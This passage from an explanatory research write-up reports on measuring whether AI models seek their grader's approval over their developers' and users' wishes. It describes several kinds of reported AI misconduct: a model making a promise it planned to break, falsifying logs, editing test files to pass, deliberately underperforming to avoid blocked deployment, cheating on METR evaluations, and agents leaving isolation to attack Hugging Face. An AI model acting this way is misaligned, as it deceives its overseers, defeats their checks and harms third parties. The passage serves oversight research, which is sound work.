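| Ignores both and likes comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Ordinary grades don't distinguish the first two models if the grader rewards what the developer wants. The fine-tuning makes each model believe that the grader and the developer disagree, so the two models write different programs, and the experiment can distinguish them without a faulty grader. Subtracting the second copy's rate removes any preference for comprehensions that is unrelated to the grader or the developer.

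The documents have to describe both parties because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early experiments, the documents described only one party. A model the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about a fictional European regulation favouring comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. A model that cares only about its users could likewise adopt the grader's style if it assumed that users preferred that style too. The model can't make this inference when the documents give the parties opposite preferences.

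For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues replace the rates with their log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move further. On this scale, a change from 50% to 73% counts about as much as one from 90% to 96%.

### Models whose goal the researchers knew

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please different parties: the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to favour one party in tasks where the three parties' preferences conflicted, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing this party appeared to be its own goal, and trained it on the result.

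On a set of 100 short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it was meant to please. The version meant to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other coding evaluations, the grader and leadership versions again favoured their intended parties, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader.

Højmark and colleagues blame that version rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users moved the gap towards users on all four evaluations. They had also seen earlier versions move further towards users with more varied training. Their defence is plausible, but it means a positive grader gap doesn't prove that a model cares more about its grader than about its users. How the gap changes across versions of the same model is safer evidence than its absolute size.

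The researchers also acknowledge that a small amount of imitation may have taught these models surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A method that detects such patterns might not work as well on a goal that developed over a long run of reinforcement learning.

### Fourteen coding evaluations

For o3, the researchers used four checkpoints from the capabilities run and tested three style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle an error or stop. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in all six possible pairs. European law served as a control because it has little relevance to writing code. Testing each conflict in both directions required 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint.

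The researchers ran each copy through 14 coding evaluations, four of which they had used for gpt-oss-120b. The other ten put a programming task inside a moral conflict. In one, the model files an airworthiness report for an airline whose sensor readings all exceed the legal limit. In these ten, the researchers scored only code style, not whether the model behaved honestly. They included these tasks because they expected a model to think more about grading in ambiguous situations than in routine work.

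Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader trended upwards during the run, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
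| Promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These numbers are probabilities that the gap grew, not measures of how much it grew. In the comparisons without the grader, the probabilities ranged from 0.623 to 0.980, but the gaps changed comparatively little. So the run seems to have changed how the model responded to its grader, rather than to authorities in general.

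The increase depends on the task. For the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew, and the results for the programming exercises were inconclusive. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The model may have thought less about the grader during these tasks, or recalled the documents less often. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, rather than of the model in general.

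Better recall could also explain part of the overall increase. In the ten added evaluations, among the samples with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint mentioned the invented preferences about 1% of the time and the late one about 11%. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only samples that recalled a preference correctly and mixed none up. The probability of an increase was still at least 0.997 for all three comparisons with the grader. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples on any of the added tasks, and none on several, so the result is only weak evidence against this explanation.

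Other explanations fit the results less well. The increase remained when the researchers compared samples with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain rates instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint judged the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for every party. A scan of about 21,000 samples from the o3 checkpoints found none in which the model expressed suspicion that its new beliefs were fake. The researchers have not yet tested the grader against something closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide. If the late checkpoint favoured the grader over that too, a growing interest in code quality would be a less likely explanation.

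On the four original evaluations, when the o3 checkpoints mentioned the invented preferences, they almost always mentioned the grader's and rarely anyone else's. They could recall the other party's preference when the researchers asked directly. In many samples, the model may therefore have followed the grader because it recalled only the grader's preference, not because it weighed the developer's wishes and rejected them. That would still show some attention to the grader, but it would be weaker evidence of a goal than a deliberate choice against the developer.

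### A promise to a supervisor

A model might follow its grader on something as minor as quotation marks but not on anything important, so the researchers wrote another set of documents, this time about honesty. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses this.

They then gave the model a programming task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool. A supervisor would grant the access it needed only if it promised never to use that tool. The model could keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish the task. Each rate below comes from about 300 samples.

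| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | broke the promise in 40% | broke the promise in 24% | 16 points |
| Late | broke the promise in 87% | broke the promise in 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint, but multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

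The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at about the same high rate before it trained on any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing changed its behaviour little. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise, even though those documents said the leadership wanted the task done. In both cases, it did what it believed the grader rewarded.

In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the tests would fail if it stopped and explained the problem honestly. It then made the promise, planning to break it. This looks much more like a deliberate choice than most of the code-style samples.

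At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the model's rate of broken promises well below where it had been. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model more honest simply by mentioning honesty and promises so often. If this effect was equally strong in both copies, subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes most of it. But neither the 40% nor the 24% can be taken as the rate that the early model's belief about its grader would produce on its own. At the late checkpoint, the documents in which the grader rewards finishing barely lowered the rate. Either the repeated mentions of honesty affected that model less, or its belief about the grader cancelled their effect.

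Each condition also used a single fine-tuned copy. In a separate check, the researchers repeated one fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, and the rates of comprehensions differed by at most six points. The five runs shared most of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger. It would have to be far larger to explain a difference of 78 points, but it could more easily explain the early checkpoint's 16 points.

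In a second scenario, Log Falsification, the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The result was similar, with a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. Because the researchers used the same fine-tuned copies, this is evidence that the effect extends beyond one scenario, but not that new documents would produce it again.

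### Two models that had learned to hack

Redwood Research supplied two models, one trained from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, both were rewarded for any solution that passed the tests, and they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues had no part in training either model, so they could use both as an independent check on the method.

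On the short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were only 2 and 15 points. Redwood Research also had the impression that the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b seemed to learn more thoroughly from the training and reasoned more openly about reward.

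This result suggests that, at least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat went together with a broader sensitivity to the grader. The documents never mentioned test files, so a model that had only learned to edit those files would have no reason to change how it builds a list because of what a grader supposedly likes. The effect varied between tasks here too. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps in the promise task were smaller or negative, with very wide uncertainty.

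The comparison lacks a third model trained on the same tasks with tests it couldn't edit, so we can't tell how much of the extra sensitivity came from the wrong grades and how much from reinforcement learning on code in general. The same shift also grew during o3's run, where cheating was apparently rare.

### What the o3 run leaves open

OpenAI hasn't published the run's disagreement rate q. Schoen and Nitishinskaya come closest, saying that the rate of observed successful reward hacking remained very low across all the training environments, but they give no number. Even an exact number would not determine q, because q also counts loopholes that the model never used.

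We therefore can't use the run to choose between the two thresholds calculated earlier from invented values. A q of 0.1%, for example, would be well above the lower threshold but well below the higher one. Wrong grades might not have been necessary, since in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, attention to the grader can spread under correct grades if it helps early in training. Repeating part of the run with repaired graders would distinguish between these explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

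The measurement also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for itself from one that wants it as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both. Either kind of model follows the grader as long as it believes the grader's verdict matters, so the two may differ only once they stop believing that.

The evidence that metagaming grows during training comes from a single run, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that it also increased in more recent ones. Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs that Anthropic has found in its Claude models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and when researchers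 suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, it received less reward. This suggests that thinking about the grader increased the model's reward in those environments, as the invariance argument requires, although interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it worse at its work in general.

### After safety training

The checkpoints in these experiments were not the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also gone through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model in several scenarios, and the results were very uneven:

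| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Quiz in which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In Log Falsification, the safety training nearly eliminated the falsified reports and the reasoning about graders. In the quiz, the released model reasoned about oversight more than twice as often as before and also deliberately underperformed more often.

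Even the improvement in Log Falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have come to act honestly because it should, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. Safety training also uses graders, so a model that already works out what graders reward could pass by learning that these ones reward honesty. The method of opposite beliefs might help distinguish the two explanations, but Højmark and colleagues applied it only to o3 checkpoints from before safety training. Further capabilities training may also undo some of the change. When OpenAI gave more of it to models that had been through safety training, their reasoning about the reward process increased again, though nobody has studied this in depth.

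In everyday use, written reasoning of this kind is very rare. Automated flagging and manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, the figure was about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two rates come from different models and count different units, so they don't show that one product is worse than the other. They also exclude any reasoning the models didn't write down.

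### Cheating on tests in 2026

More recent agents have also cheated outside training, during tests of their abilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the nonprofit METR tried to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

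GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. A third treatment gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to Tabbit's (2026) summary. METR considers none of the three figures reliable, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

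The lowest figure counts only tasks the model completed as intended, whereas the highest also counts those where it satisfied the grader by other means. For this model, including the latter raises the estimate more than twentyfold. This difference doesn't establish which goal the model had, since habits learned by rote can also produce a high rate of cheating.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. But Apollo Research, the safety organisation that worked with OpenAI on the o3 measurements, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without writing it down.

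The other case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

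Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the main motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked.

The agents spent days on organised research into an unfamiliar scorer, which fits a general aim of satisfying the grader much better than a habit of repeating familiar exploits. However, agents that took a high score to be their assigned task might have done the same. The investigators also had to infer the motive partly from the agents' own records, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.
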